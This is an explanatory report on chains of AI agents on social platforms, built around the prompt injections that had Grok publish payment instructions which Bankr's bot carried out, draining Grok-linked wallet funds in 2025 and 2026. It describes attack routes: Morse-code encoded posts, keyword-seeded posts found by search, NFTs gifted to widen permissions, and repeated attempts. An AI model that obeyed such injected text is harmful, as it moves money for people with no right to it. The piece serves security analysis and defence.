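# Chains of AI agents on social platforms: when one agent's public post triggers another agent's actions

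## How a public post becomes another agent's command

Some accounts on social platforms are run by software. Grok, xAI's AI assistant on the platform X, replies publicly when people address it. Other automated accounts carry out requests that users post, such as making a payment or creating a cryptocurrency token. Sometimes an assistant writes the post that triggers a payment. The two programs then form a relay chain, which is two or more AI agents arranged so that one agent's output is another's input. Anyone who can influence what the assistant writes therefore has some influence over the money. In May 2026, an attacker used such a chain to move tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000 out of a wallet linked to Grok, according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026).

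### Agents and their context

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. On its own it only produces text, so to make an agent, developers surround the model with software that can act on that text. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) divide this software into a harness and a scaffold. The harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to the model. The scaffold gives the model tools and services, such as a memory or access to a website. The agent runs in a loop of planning a step, taking it and observing the outcome. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) defines an agent as also keeping track of its state from one turn to the next, and includes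 messages to other agents among its ways of acting on the world.

Many bots on social platforms meet neither definition. A bot may call a language model once per post to work out what the author wants, and leave everything else to ordinary code. Reid and colleagues would class that as a workflow. The distinction matters little in a relay chain, because the trouble starts when a language model interprets a stranger's text, whether or not it runs in a loop. We therefore use "agent" for these simpler bots too. A posting agent is an AI assistant that publishes text on a platform, usually in reply to whoever addresses it. An executing agent reads posts and acts on them, for example by sending funds.

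A model's context is the text it receives at a given step. An agent's context can include the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the earlier conversation, whatever the agent has fetched (a web page, a post, an email) and the model's own working notes. The model receives all of this as one continuous stream of tokens, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. Developers add tags to mark where each passage came from, and they intend the model to use those tags to decide which instructions to follow. The developer's instructions are meant to take priority over the user's, and the model is meant to use fetched material only as information, never following instructions in it.

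Models do not reliably follow the tags. Ye and colleagues found that a model identifies the source of a passage by how the passage sounds, so it can treat a sentence buried in a web page as a user's request simply because it is phrased like one. When models do refuse such a sentence, they are often matching a pattern from their training, and they can still follow the same instruction when it is worded differently.

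Prompt injection is text placed where a language model will read it, which the model then treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides an instruction in their CV for the model to approve it for interview. This is an indirect prompt injection because the candidate does it without access to the recruiter's system.

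Security engineers have dealt with a similar fault in databases, which for years ran commands that attackers typed into web forms. They fixed it by setting the structure of each query before the visitor's input arrived, so that the database could only handle the input as data. This fix depends on the database language having a grammar, which lets a parser separate a command from a value. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) traces the difficulty with language models to the lack of any such grammar in ordinary English. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in a model that processes instructions and data in one shared space, unless something enforces a separation between them. The rate of successful attacks can still be low, but nobody can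 promise that an executing agent will never misread a post.

An executing agent is harder to defend than the recruiter's model. A CV should contain no commands, so the recruiter could in principle treat any command in one as an attack. But posts addressed to an executing agent are supposed to contain commands, so detecting one tells its developer little. The developer has to determine whether the person behind the command was entitled to give it.

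### What the platform supplies

A chain requires very little from the platform. Every user, human or automated, has a named account, and typing @ before that name in a post mentions the account. On X, an account's notifications show the mentions and replies addressed to it, and a program can collect the same posts through X's API, its interface for outside software. In X's developer guide *User Mentions Timeline*, the sample result for a mention consists of the post's text, the author's account ID, the time, and counts of likes, replies and reposts. A bot that watches for mentions requests them repeatedly through the API.

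X requires automated accounts to carry a label and name their operator, lets them reply only to users who engaged first, and requires prior approval for AI-generated replies. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that X tightened these rules in February 2026, so that most developers' programs may now reply to a post only if its author mentioned or quoted the bot, though enterprise customers are exempt. These rules limit what bots may write to people but do little to break a relay chain, because an assistant's post that mentions an executing agent counts as an invitation to reply, and a bot that moves money in response to a post can do so without replying.

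### From a question to an action

In a hypothetical case, Wren is an AI assistant that answers anyone who mentions it. Namedesk, an agent built by a different company, registers web addresses for people who ask in a post. A woman starting a choir asks Wren to think of a name and have Namedesk register it. Wren replies publicly with the name Low Tide Singers, mentions Namedesk, and asks it to register the matching address. Namedesk reads the reply and registers the address.

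| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone addresses the posting agent | The person's own request, or text copied from elsewhere | A public post that mentions the agent | The person, from an ordinary account |
| The posting agent replies in public | That post, the operator's standing instructions, and anything the agent looks up | A public post under the agent's name | The posting agent's operator |
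| The executing agent reads the reply | The reply's text and the ID of the account that wrote it | A structured order: an action and its details | The executing agent's operator |
| An action follows | The order, plus the wallet or customer record on file for that account | A registration, a transfer, a new token | The executing agent's operator and its suppliers |

A hop is the step from the text an agent reads to the text or action it produces. The four rows of the table form a chain of two hops, one by Wren and one by Namedesk.

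The route in the top row is easy to use. In March 2025, X began letting users tag Grok in posts, with only a few restrictions, according to heise online's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X*. According to Grok's description of the feature, users could continue the conversation by replying without a new tag, but heise online got no answer to a follow-up it tried on 7 March. X says Grok can also search public posts and the live web before answering, so its context can include text by people who never addressed it.

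Privy's *Bankr Twitter bot guide* provides sample code for the bottom half of the table. Privy supplies wallets to Bankr, a service that takes cryptocurrency orders in posts on X, and the guide is a tutorial for developers who want to build something similar. The tutorial's bot checks for new mentions every ten seconds. It passes the text of each post to a language model, with an instruction to extract the poster's intent in a fixed format. For example, the model turns a chatty request to send 0.01 ETH (a cryptocurrency) to a friend into four fields: the action, the amount, the currency and the recipient. Ordinary code then looks up the poster's wallet, creates one if none is on file, and sends the transaction.

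The sample code has no step in which anyone confirms the order. This is a tutorial, and a live service may well add checks, so it is weak evidence about how Bankr itself works. The code passes the language model the post's text and ID, the author's ID and the accounts mentioned, but not the conversation that led the author to write the post. If Namedesk's developers had followed the same pattern, the program would receive a request from Wren's account, with nothing about the woman with the choir, then file the new address under that account and bill it.

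### Why anyone would build this

The main attraction of Bankr's bot is convenience. *From Terminal to Timeline* (May, 2025) describes how a user tags the bot in a plain-language post and gets a token or a wallet without installing an app or managing keys. May was writing for Privy, which sells the wallets, so some enthusiasm is to be expected. The article also presents publicity as a benefit, since everyone on the platform can watch a token launch and has the same access to it. Each public order therefore advertises the bot, and it also shows every onlooker, well-meaning or not, which wording gets a result.

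Clanker is a bot that creates a token from a single post on the social network Farcaster, and AI agents were among its intended users from early on. Peaster (2024), in *Making Memecoins in Seconds with AI on Farcaster*, recommended it to people without technical skills and to other AI agents. An agent called Aether had recently used it to launch a token named LUM.

### Operators who are strangers to each other

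The two operators don't need to know each other for the four steps to happen, and Wren's makers may never have heard of Namedesk. After the May 2026 transfer, Bankr's founder, who goes by 0xDeployer, said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet, as BeInCrypto reported in *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. According to the founder's statements in CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with its service, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. With this design, an assistant can acquire a wallet by writing a post, even if nobody at its company signed up for one.

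Bankr's *Twitter Agent Skill*, a set of instructions for running a posting agent on X, forbids the agent to tag Bankr's bot unless a human has approved that draft. The stated reason is that the bot carries out transfers, swaps and token launches when an account with a wallet tags it. The rule is sensible, but it applies only to operators who install the instructions, and the operator of a general-purpose assistant that answers the whole platform has no particular reason to install them.

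Linked agents inside a single company work under different conditions, which Reid and colleagues call singular governance. One organisation sets every agent's goals and permissions and controls the channels between them. In some of the tightly limited systems they learned about from industry, an agent that hands over a task passes on the whole of the original context, so the next agent can work from what the customer actually wrote. Prompt injection can happen there too, but an outsider first has to get text into the system, whereas a posting agent on a social platform is designed to take text from outsiders. If a private chain goes wrong, one organisation can change both ends of it.

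Open environments are at the far end of Reid and colleagues' scale. Agents there deal with unknown counterparties under no common authority, and Reid and colleagues advise treating any counterparty as possibly hostile. X is somewhat hard to place on this scale because it sets rules for every bot on the platform. But those rules mostly cover labels, spam and unwanted contact, so the operators of a relay chain have no shared rule for who may order a payment through an assistant's account.

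In the choir example, the gap costs a few dollars and leads to an awkward email. The founder wanted a name and a web address. Wren's operator wanted an assistant that gives helpful answers, and may not have wanted it to register anything. Namedesk's operator wanted to serve the customer who wrote the post, and its records list that customer as Wren. If the request were for a large transfer instead of a web address, the same confusion would be worth exploiting, which is why David C likens language models to a "confused deputy", a program that someone tricks into using its own authority for a person who lacks it. Each operator can point to a post and say that the system did what the post asked, so it is unclear whose wishes the final action expresses.

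## The transfers from Grok's wallet in 2025 and 2026

Grok got its wallet by posting, much as Wren got a customer record. Mentioning Bankr's bot is enough to create a wallet automatically, according to CoinGlass' *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X*. Privy runs these wallets on servers, and May explained in March 2025 that this lets Bankr's bot make transactions on a user's behalf. The user doesn't have to handle a private key, the secret code that authorises payments from a wallet.

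Whoever controls the X account controls the wallet, and Bankr's team added, in a statement that BeInCrypto quoted after the 2026 transfer, that Bankr holds neither the money nor the keys. This rule is reasonable for most users, because controlling an account normally means having its password. But Grok's account publicly replies to strangers all day, so people without its password can choose some of the words it posts, and Bankr's bot acts on those words. In spring 2025, mleejr worried in *Grok’s Million Dollar Moment is Loading* that only X login details protected the wallet, but somebody had already taken money from it without them.

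### The DRB token

On 7 March 2025, an X user called domin asked Grok for the name and ticker (the short trading code) of a token to launch through Bankr. According to mleejr, xAI had launched Grok's official X account the evening before. Grok proposed the name DebtReliefBot and the ticker DRB in a reply that began "For BankrBot deployment" (reproduced in ForkLog, 2025). Bankr's bot then used Clanker to launch the token on the Base blockchain.

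Sources disagree about who ordered the token's launch. Peaster (2025), in *The Bankr $DRB Surge*, wrote that the user deployed the token after Grok had suggested the name. According to May, Grok triggered the launch and the creation of the wallet. Grok's reply reads like advice to domin rather than an order, but the creator's share of the trading fees went to Grok's wallet. Either Bankr's software treated the advice as an order from Grok's account, or it accepted someone else's order and credited Grok.

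Bankr required an account to hold 5 million of Bankr's own tokens before it could create a new token. CoinGlass reported that Grok's wallet held too few when Grok made its suggestion, but the launch still went ahead. Such a rule is a weak barrier anyway, since anyone can send tokens to a wallet without its owner's consent.

Grok's wallet earned substantial fees as DRB's creator. Clanker places a new token's whole supply in a trading pool, where people swap ether (ETH) for it and pay a fee on each trade. The creator's share arrives in both currencies, as mleejr explained, so the wallet accumulated both ether and DRB. Traders liked the novelty of a token that Grok had named. Peaster reported that DRB's market value reached $38 million within three days, and May counted 96,000 traders in under two weeks. Other users asked Grok for more names and launched at least 16 more tokens through Bankr.

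### The first transfer, March 2025

Later on 7 March, a user prompted Grok to have the fees sent out of the wallet, and Bankr's bot sent them. Peaster put the amount at about 4 ETH. Some later retellings say the user posted an image and got Grok to read out the text in it. Peaster, writing a week after the event, said only that the user manipulated Grok, so the image is less certain than the transfer.

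In the first hop, Grok read the user's post and publicly replied with text that worked as a payment request. Grok's operator, xAI, had no check to catch draft replies that another company's bot would treat as a command. xAI had little reason to build one, because Grok's account had been on the platform for only about a day.

In the second hop, Bankr's bot read Grok's reply and made a transfer from Grok's wallet. This can happen without any malfunction. In a bot built like the one in Privy's tutorial, the code can pick the right wallet and the language model can read the order correctly, but a stranger still gets the money because neither step checks who prompted the post's author to write it.

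Bankr responded by having its bot ignore Grok. According to ForkLog, Bankr's founder explained that Grok "was not designed for responsibly managing its own wallet". This stopped the spending, but people kept trading DRB, and the creator's fees kept going into a wallet that nobody was looking after.

A much larger figure, $330,000, also circulates for the 2025 loss. It can't be the value of 4 ETH. Ether traded at a little over $2,000 that day, which makes the transfer worth less than $10,000. The wallet's earnings suggest where the larger number may have come from:

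| When | Fees earned by Grok's wallet | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March 2025 | More than $200,000 | The team behind Base, in a post that ForkLog reproduced |
| Three days after the launch | $270,000 | Bankr's founder, as ForkLog reported |
| 14 March 2025 | More than $600,000 since the transfer | Peaster |
| End of March 2025 | Approaching $1 million | mleejr |

On these figures, the total passed $330,000 some days after the transfer, when Bankr's bot was no longer acting on Grok's instructions. The number therefore looks like what the wallet had earned, which someone later mistook for the amount stolen. This is an inference, and part of the gap could come from counting DRB as well as ether. Peaster's 4 ETH is the better figure for the theft, because it dates from the following week and Peaster linked it to the post in question.

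### The second transfer, May 2026

Fourteen months later, the wallet held at least 3 billion DRB. Bankr had since rewritten its agent and left out the block on Grok. On 4 May 2026, Bankr's bot announced on X that it had sent 3 billion DRB to an address that turned out to belong to an attacker.

CryptoSlate reconstructed the sequence from posts on X. The attacker first ensured, or noted, that Grok's wallet held a membership token, then posted a message with Morse code and some distracting formatting. Grok decoded the message and replied in plain English, tagging Bankr's bot and asking it to send the tokens. The bot treated the reply as a command and made the transfer. According to BeInCrypto, the attacker moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them, and the attacker's X profile disappeared within minutes.

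The transfer is publicly recorded in block 45,543,997 of the Base blockchain. Bankr's team has said that a prompt injection got Grok to issue the instruction. The contents of the original post are much less certain, because its author apparently deleted it before anyone saved a copy, and CryptoSlate could not examine it. In *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet*, John mentioned Morse code only as a technique from similar attacks.

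The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026) qualifies the Morse code account with "reportedly". The OECD entry states it as fact, but in an AI-generated summary. The account is probably right, since several onlookers described Morse code at the time, but nobody can now check the message's exact wording or what else it contained.

Grok also posted about the incident, and John treated that post as confirmation. The post adds little evidence, because an assistant answering a question about recent news has to rely on what it can find, which in this case probably included the same onlookers' posts.

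The two transfers have the same structure:

| Hop | What went in | What came out | Operator | Missing check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, March 2025 | A user's post, by some accounts with text in an image | A public reply that worked as a payment request | xAI | Whether another bot would read the reply as an order |
| Bankr's bot, March 2025 | Grok's reply | A transfer of about 4 ETH | Bankr | Who had prompted the reply, and whether they had any right to the money |
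| Grok, May 2026 | A post with an encoded message, reportedly in Morse code | A plain-English payment instruction that tagged Bankr's bot | xAI | Whether the decoded text was an order, before Grok published it |
| Bankr's bot, May 2026 | Grok's reply | A transfer of 3 billion DRB | Bankr | The same as in 2025, and any limit on the amount or the recipient |

Some reports don't clearly separate the two operators, xAI and Bankr. John described Bankr as a layer inside Grok's own setup and wrote that the membership token let Grok's agent move funds by itself. Statements from Bankr's team describe a looser arrangement, in which Bankr tied the wallet to Grok's X account and Grok's part was to publish a reply. In that arrangement, xAI ran an assistant that would decode a puzzle for anyone who asked, but Bankr, not xAI, had connected the assistant's replies to money.

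It also explains why the settings Bankr offered account owners were of little use here. After the transfer, the founder pointed to several of them, including a switch that stops the bot from acting on an account's replies on X. Turning on that switch would have prevented the theft. But people won't change a wallet's settings unless they know it exists and think of it as theirs, and this one had no administrator at xAI. Only a default protection could have helped, such as the $500 limit per transaction that Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* now lists.

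### The membership token

Between the two transfers, Bankr introduced a paid membership called Bankr Club. Its early membership cards were NFTs (non-fungible tokens), unique digital items that a wallet can hold. By all accounts, Grok's wallet held one of these cards on 4 May 2026. The accounts differ on how the card got there and how much it mattered.

John wrote that the attacker had sent the card to Grok's wallet as a gift, and credited much of the story to an X user called Jeremybtc. BeInCrypto and the AI Incident Database also say the attacker sent it. CryptoSlate wrote that the attacker "identified" the card in the wallet before the incident, which suggests that it was already there. Both versions can be true, since an attacker who had sent the card would know where it was. But sending the card to prepare the wallet for a theft implies more planning than finding it there and using it.

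The version in which the NFT was a gift seems more likely. BeInCrypto names the address that the attacker used, and an NFT transfer on Base leaves a public record of the sender and the time, so anyone can check the transfer, whereas the post has been deleted.

Accounts differ on what the card unlocked. According to John, Grok's wallet could make only limited transfers by default, and the card opened up Bankr's full set of tools, including signing and sending payments without manual approval. BeInCrypto also reported that the card activated full transfer capabilities. CryptoSlate said more cautiously that the card expanded the wallet's transfer privileges and was only one part of the explanation.

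Bankr's published terms don't fit this account well. When Peaster wrote in March 2025, Bankr was still preparing to launch the Club, with 1,000 NFTs for heavy users. Its bot had already sent 4 ETH out of Grok's wallet, so a transfer did not require a membership card at that point. *Getting Started with Bankr Terminal*, a later Bankless guide, lists the benefits of a $20 monthly membership as unlimited messages (free users had ten a day), lower fees and priority for replies on X. Non-members with money in their wallets could still make transactions.

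By June 2026 the terms had changed again, and according to Bankr's help page on the Club, users needed either a subscription or prepaid credits to use the agent at all. If that rule already applied on 4 May, Grok's wallet would have needed some form of membership before the bot would act on its posts, and a gift of membership would make sense as the first step of the attack. But the same page describes the original Club NFTs as commemorative collectibles that do not confer membership. If the card did work, then either Bankr changed that policy after the theft, the card came from a different issue, or the software accepted cards that the policy excluded. In the statement that BeInCrypto quoted, Bankr's team attributed the transfer to the prompt injection alone and did not mention the card.

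So the card probably widened what the bot would do for Grok's account, but the evidence for this comes mainly from outsiders. If they are right, the design had the same weakness as the 5-million-token rule of 2025. Bankr granted powers to a wallet based on its contents, and a wallet's owner can't control what other people put in it. An attacker could give Grok's account new powers for the price of a membership card, without anyone at xAI having to accept them.

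### What was lost and what came back

Sources agree that 3 billion DRB left the wallet, but their dollar figures differ because DRB's price moves and reporters valued the tokens at different moments. BeInCrypto's headline gives $150,000, though its article gives a value near $174,000 at the time of the transfer, the same as John's figure. CryptoSlate gave a range of $155,000 to $200,000, and the AI Incident Database used about $200,000. At $174,000, each token was worth roughly six thousandths of a cent, so a small change in price changes the total by thousands of dollars. The attacker may well have received less than any of these sums, since selling so many tokens at once tends to push the price down.

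Bankr's founder said that 80% of the funds had been returned and that the remaining 20% was to be discussed with the DRB community. At the $174,000 valuation, 20% is about $35,000. It isn't clear what the 80% is a share of. The attacker had already sold the tokens, so the repayment could have been 80% of the sale proceeds or, if the attacker bought tokens back, 80% of the original number, which would be a different amount of money.

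The circumstances of the return are also disputed. CryptoSlate cited reports that the attacker was keeping some of the DRB as an informal bug bounty, a reward companies pay to people who report security flaws. A group called the DRB Task Force rejected that description and called the whole affair theft. It said the attacker offered to give back 80% only after community members had found out his personal details. If the Task Force is right, the recovery depended on the attacker being careless about his identity, because nothing in Bankr's system or on the blockchain could have reversed the payment.

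### The fourteen wallets

On 19 May 2026, two weeks after the second transfer, Bankr posted that an attacker had accessed 14 of its users' wallets. It suspended swaps, transfers and token launches while it investigated, and promised to reimburse all losses, according to Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026).

The size of the loss is uncertain. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* (2026) put it at $170,000 or more. Bitcoinist reported that some users had lost as much as $150,000 from a single wallet. If the total were $170,000, one loss of that size would leave only $20,000 for the other thirteen wallets. Yu Xian, a founder of the blockchain security firm SlowMist, traced three addresses linked to the attacker that held a total of $440,000, though some of that money may have come from elsewhere. The two incidents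 are easy to confuse because the $170,000 estimate is close to the value of the DRB transfer.

The theory that the attacker had exploited the trust between Grok and Bankr's bot came from a reply by Bankr's bot itself, which described an exploit "targeting the trust layer between automated agents". Yu Xian quoted the reply in a Chinese post, identifying the source in the first line, and added that the attack appeared to be aimed at Grok and Bankrbot. The Merkle reproduced his post, but it and Bitcoinist both attributed the theory to him. The Merkle also described commands hidden in Morse code. Many readers were thus told that the cause was the same as on 4 May.

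An automated reply is poor evidence about a security breach. The bot uses a language model to answer whoever addresses it, and there is no sign that it had access to the investigation. It may have been describing the Grok transfer of two weeks earlier, which was Bankr's best-known incident. Once a respected security researcher repeated the reply, news outlets could report it as his finding.

The theory also does not easily explain how so many wallets were involved. Under Bankr's rule, a post can spend only the money in the posting account's wallet, so tricking Grok would give an attacker access only to Grok's wallet. To empty 14 wallets this way, the attacker would have needed either a fault that let Grok's posts move other people's money or a payment order posted from each victim's account. Such orders would have been public, and BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached*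 (2026) mentions none. After 4 May, Bankr also said publicly that it had put a stronger block on Grok's account, and that block would have had to fail within a fortnight.

The main rival explanation is that the attacker obtained the wallets' private keys and did not need either bot. One victim, the entrepreneur Austen Allred, lost the ether from a wallet connected to an AI assistant project, but the attacker did not take his memecoins. Bitcoinist reported that Allred had found no sign of anyone else logging in to his Bankr account, and took this to suggest stolen keys. That is evidence against a stolen password, but it does less to distinguish stolen keys from a manipulated bot, because the person who emptied Grok's wallet on 4 May never logged in to anything either.

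Bankr's advice to the victims weakly suggests that their keys were compromised. The company told them to abandon the affected wallets, create new ones on a clean device with a fresh seed phrase (the list of words from which a wallet derives its keys), and check their computers for malware. These steps would not protect anyone against a bot that acts on the wrong posts. But almost any crypto company would give the same advice before it knew what had happened, so the advice may not reflect what Bankr suspected.

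On 10 June, the security firm QuillAudits listed Bankr, with a loss of $170,000, among companies that had lost funds to compromised keys in its monthly newsletter, *The Quill Sentinel May 2026* (2026). The newsletter gives no evidence for the classification.

Bankr does not appear to have published a post-mortem, and the cause of the 14-wallet compromise is not publicly established. The stolen-key explanation accounts more easily for the number of wallets, but no published forensic evidence supports it. Until such evidence is published, the compromise should not count as a third example of a relay chain.

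## Who can put text in front of each agent

In both transfers from Grok's wallet, the attacker appears to have addressed Grok in a post. An attacker could also have used other routes, because an assistant reads much text by people who never mention it, and the agent that carries out the actions has other inputs.

| Agent | Input | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Posting agent | Direct mentions | Anyone the platform lets address the agent |
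| Posting agent | The thread above the mention | The authors of the earlier posts |
| Posting agent | Quoted posts | The original author, and whoever chose to quote them |
| Posting agent | Images, and the metadata of links and videos | Whoever uploaded the file or runs the linked site |
| Posting agent | Search results | Anyone who posts on the platform or publishes a web page |
| Posting agent | Stored memory | Anyone whose earlier text influenced what the agent saved |
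| Posting agent | Standing instructions and code | The operator |
| Executing agent | Mentions and replies | The accounts it takes orders from, and whoever influences their posts |
| Executing agent | Orders through other apps or an API key | Whoever holds the linked account or the key |
| Executing agent | Records it looks up, such as token names | Whoever created the record |
| Executing agent | Its own memory | Anyone whose earlier text influenced what the agent saved |
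| Executing agent | Permissions | The operator, the account holder and, in some designs, anyone who can send the wallet a token |

### What the posting agent reads

Mentions alone let a very large number of people put text in front of an agent. Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, in *Grok in the Wild*, counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last seven days of August 2025, when both free and paying accounts could use it. In March 2026, Grok stopped answering free accounts that tagged it. The cheapest plan that still included the feature cost 8 euros a month, according to El Español's *Adiós al "Grok, esto es cierto?"* (2026). If that rule still applied in May, the attacker needed a subscription to reach a wallet holding about $174,000 in tokens. Landymore, in *Elon Musk Just Made a Small Change That Speaks Volumes*, guessed that the restriction was meant to save money or to rein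 in Grok after a run of scandals, neither of which has much to do with wallets.

The paywall applies to the person who tags Grok, but much of what Grok reads comes from someone else. In a sample of 41,735 exchanges from August to November 2025, Mei and colleagues found that only about 6% of the posts calling on Grok began a conversation. The rest were replies, and half the sample came from deep in a thread. Some posts contained only the tag, so Grok had to infer the request from the posts above. Then the author of an earlier post supplies nearly all the words, possibly from a free account, and the subscriber who tags Grok may be a bystander.

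People also ask Grok to summarise a linked article, translate a video or identify something in a picture, so the text it reads may come from someone without an X account. Some people have hidden links in a video's metadata for Grok to repeat.

Search lets even more people put text in front of an agent. In early 2025, Grok 3 appeared to look up relevant posts on X before every answer. In *Grok 3 is highly vulnerable to indirect prompt injection*, Willison described how Fabian Stelzer published a post containing an instruction and a made-up keyword. When someone later used that keyword in a question, Grok answered with a haiku praising an AI product. Stelzer did not have to address Grok in that conversation or know who would ask. The made-up keyword helped because no other post was competing for it. Anyone trying to influence Grok's answers about a popular subject would have to get a post ranked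 above thousands of others.

The operator affects how much these strangers can influence an agent. When Grok published a series of antisemitic replies in July 2025, xAI blamed an update that had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Users were writing the same kinds of post before and after the update, but the new code gave their posts more weight.

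Memory is harder to assess from outside. In April 2025, phrawzty (2025), in *Grok (x.ai) prompt [2025-04-27]*, published what appear to be the standing instructions of Grok's chat version, which list access to earlier conversations, profiles, links and uploaded files. The account that replies on X may have worked differently. A clearer example is Bankr, which instructs posting agents to keep a "storyline" file, add an entry after every post, and read the file before writing the next one. Many of those posts are replies to strangers, so a stranger who gets a memorable reply can slightly influence the agent's later posts.

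### What the executing agent reads

An executing agent may read posts that never mention it. Manifold, a platform where artists sell digital works, tells artists to tag Bankr's bot in the post that offers a work for sale. Buyers can then order by replying in the thread, without tagging the bot themselves.

Bankr takes commands on Farcaster and Telegram as well as X, according to OpenSea, a marketplace for NFTs. A developer can also create an API key for an agent's Bankr account. The setup guide from Base, the blockchain on which both Grok transfers took place, advises keeping that account separate from a personal one. A stolen key would then give access only to the agent's money.

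Even a genuine order can lead the agent to text written by strangers. Base warns developers that users supply the token names, symbols and web addresses in Bankr's feed of new tokens, and that some may impersonate real projects. Several tokens can also share a symbol, so when a customer asks for a token by its symbol, the order may go to a different token with that symbol, launched by someone else.

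Developers face a tradeoff in deciding how much of a conversation to give the language model that interprets orders. Privy's tutorial bot passes the model a post without the conversation behind it, and a comment in the code marks where a developer can add more context. Adding the earlier posts would help the model detect that a stranger had asked for the payment, but it would also let every author in the thread put instructions in front of the model.

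The inventory should include permissions, even though they aren't text, because a change in permissions affects which orders the agent will accept. The membership card apparently made such a change to Grok's wallet.

### Effective writers

An agent's effective writers are all the people who can influence what it does, either directly or through other agents whose posts it reads. They matter because "whoever supplies content can change what the agent does next", according to *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a comparison of AI agents with operating systems.

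Let W(a) be the set of people who can put text directly in front of agent a, through any of the inputs in the table. If agent b acts on a's posts, and a listens to no other agent, then b's effective writers are

E(b) = W(b) ∪ W(a).

The symbol ∪ means that the combined set contains everyone who is in either. If a in turn acts on the posts of another agent, that agent's writers join the set as well, and so on back to the start of the chain. For a chain of k agents,

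E(aₖ) = W(a₁) ∪ W(a₂) ∪ … ∪ W(aₖ).

Adding an agent to the chain can enlarge the set of people able to put text in front of an agent, but never shrink it. A developer who strictly limits who may address agent b may still have no control over who reaches it through agent a.

Suppose Marta runs a bakery with an account on a platform of one million users. An executing agent manages the bakery's wallet and obeys only posts from that account. Only Marta has the password, so she is the only user who can write posts the agent will act on.

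She then connects an AI assistant to the account to answer customers in public. The assistant replies to anyone who mentions the bakery and searches the platform when it needs information. The executing agent still checks that every order comes from the bakery's account, but the assistant's replies now come from that account too. Only she could write orders before, but now any of the million users can try to get the assistant to write one, even though nobody has stolen a password or changed the wallet's settings.

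Marta restricts the assistant to questions from 400 regular customers, so only they can mention it. A million users can still indirectly put text in front of the wallet, because any of them can publish a post that the assistant might find in a search. She would do better to move the wallet to an account that the assistant can't post from. Grok's paywall has the same limitation as Marta's customer list.

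The set includes anyone who could influence the assistant, however slightly. A user whose post might turn up in one search in a thousand counts the same as a user whom the assistant answers every time. To compare their chances, Marta would need to know how often each route works.

### How repeated attempts add up

Suppose a posting agent turns an attacker's message into a usable order 30% of the time, and the executing agent carries out 90% of such orders. Both numbers are illustrative and do not come from measurements of Grok or Bankr's bot. The attack succeeds only if both hops do, so the chance of success on one attempt is

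p = 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.

With more hops, p is the product of each hop's probability of working given that the earlier hops worked.

A failed post costs the attacker little, so the attacker can try again. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For ten attempts, 0.73¹⁰ is about 0.04, so the attacker succeeds about 96% of the time. Three attempts are enough to pass 60%. An assistant that stops 70% of malicious requests offers very little protection against someone who can keep asking, even though that rate may look respectable in a test.

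| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 96% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% |

The posting agent also has to reply for an attempt to succeed. Mei and colleagues found that Grok replied to about 62% of the posts that called on it. If the 30% in the example applies only to posts that get a reply, the chance per attempt falls to 0.62 × 0.27, or about 17%. Ten attempts would still succeed at least once about 84% of the time, so ignoring more than a third of requests does little to stop repeated attempts.

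These results depend heavily on the attempts being independent, and they often won't be. If an assistant's software blocks every reply that contains a wallet address, repeating the same request ten times produces ten failures. Similarly, if 27% of possible messages always work and the rest never do, an attacker who picks one message and sends it ten times still has only a 27% chance of success, and has to vary the message to do better.

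An operator may also notice the attempts and block the attacker. But few people are likely to alert the operator, since half of Grok's replies in Mei and colleagues' sample had 20 views or fewer after 48 hours. About 15% of the replies were no longer retrievable by then, in most cases apparently because the user had deleted the post that prompted them.

Other dependencies help the attacker. Grok's replies are public, so an attacker can see how an attempt failed and change the wording, which may give later attempts better odds than the formula assumes. The two hops can also depend on each other. For example, vague messages may be the most likely to get past an assistant, but the executing agent would fail to recognise them as orders. In that case, multiplying two separately measured success rates would overstate the risk, so a developer should test the whole chain together where possible.

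### Where the text sits

The chance that an attack succeeds at a single hop depends partly on where the agent encounters the text. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where You Inject Matters* by placing the same malicious instruction in different parts of an agent's surroundings. They built 30 ordinary tasks in coding, tool use and office work, with 24 attack goals and 36 places to put the text, including web pages, emails, chat messages and project files. Scripts checked whether each attack had achieved its goal. The main success rates include only runs in which the agent had read the text, so a location doesn't score lower just because agents rarely looked there.

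The differences in the coding tasks were large. The table shows how often an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 carried out two of the attacks, one to make a secret list of files and the other to add insecure database code.

| Location of the instruction | Secret file list | Insecure database code |
|---|---|---|
| End of the user's own request | 100% | 100% |
| README file (introductory documentation) | 86% | 79% |
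| TODO file (list of planned work) | 61% | 59% |
| Data file | 30% | 28% |
| Code file | 19% | 11% |

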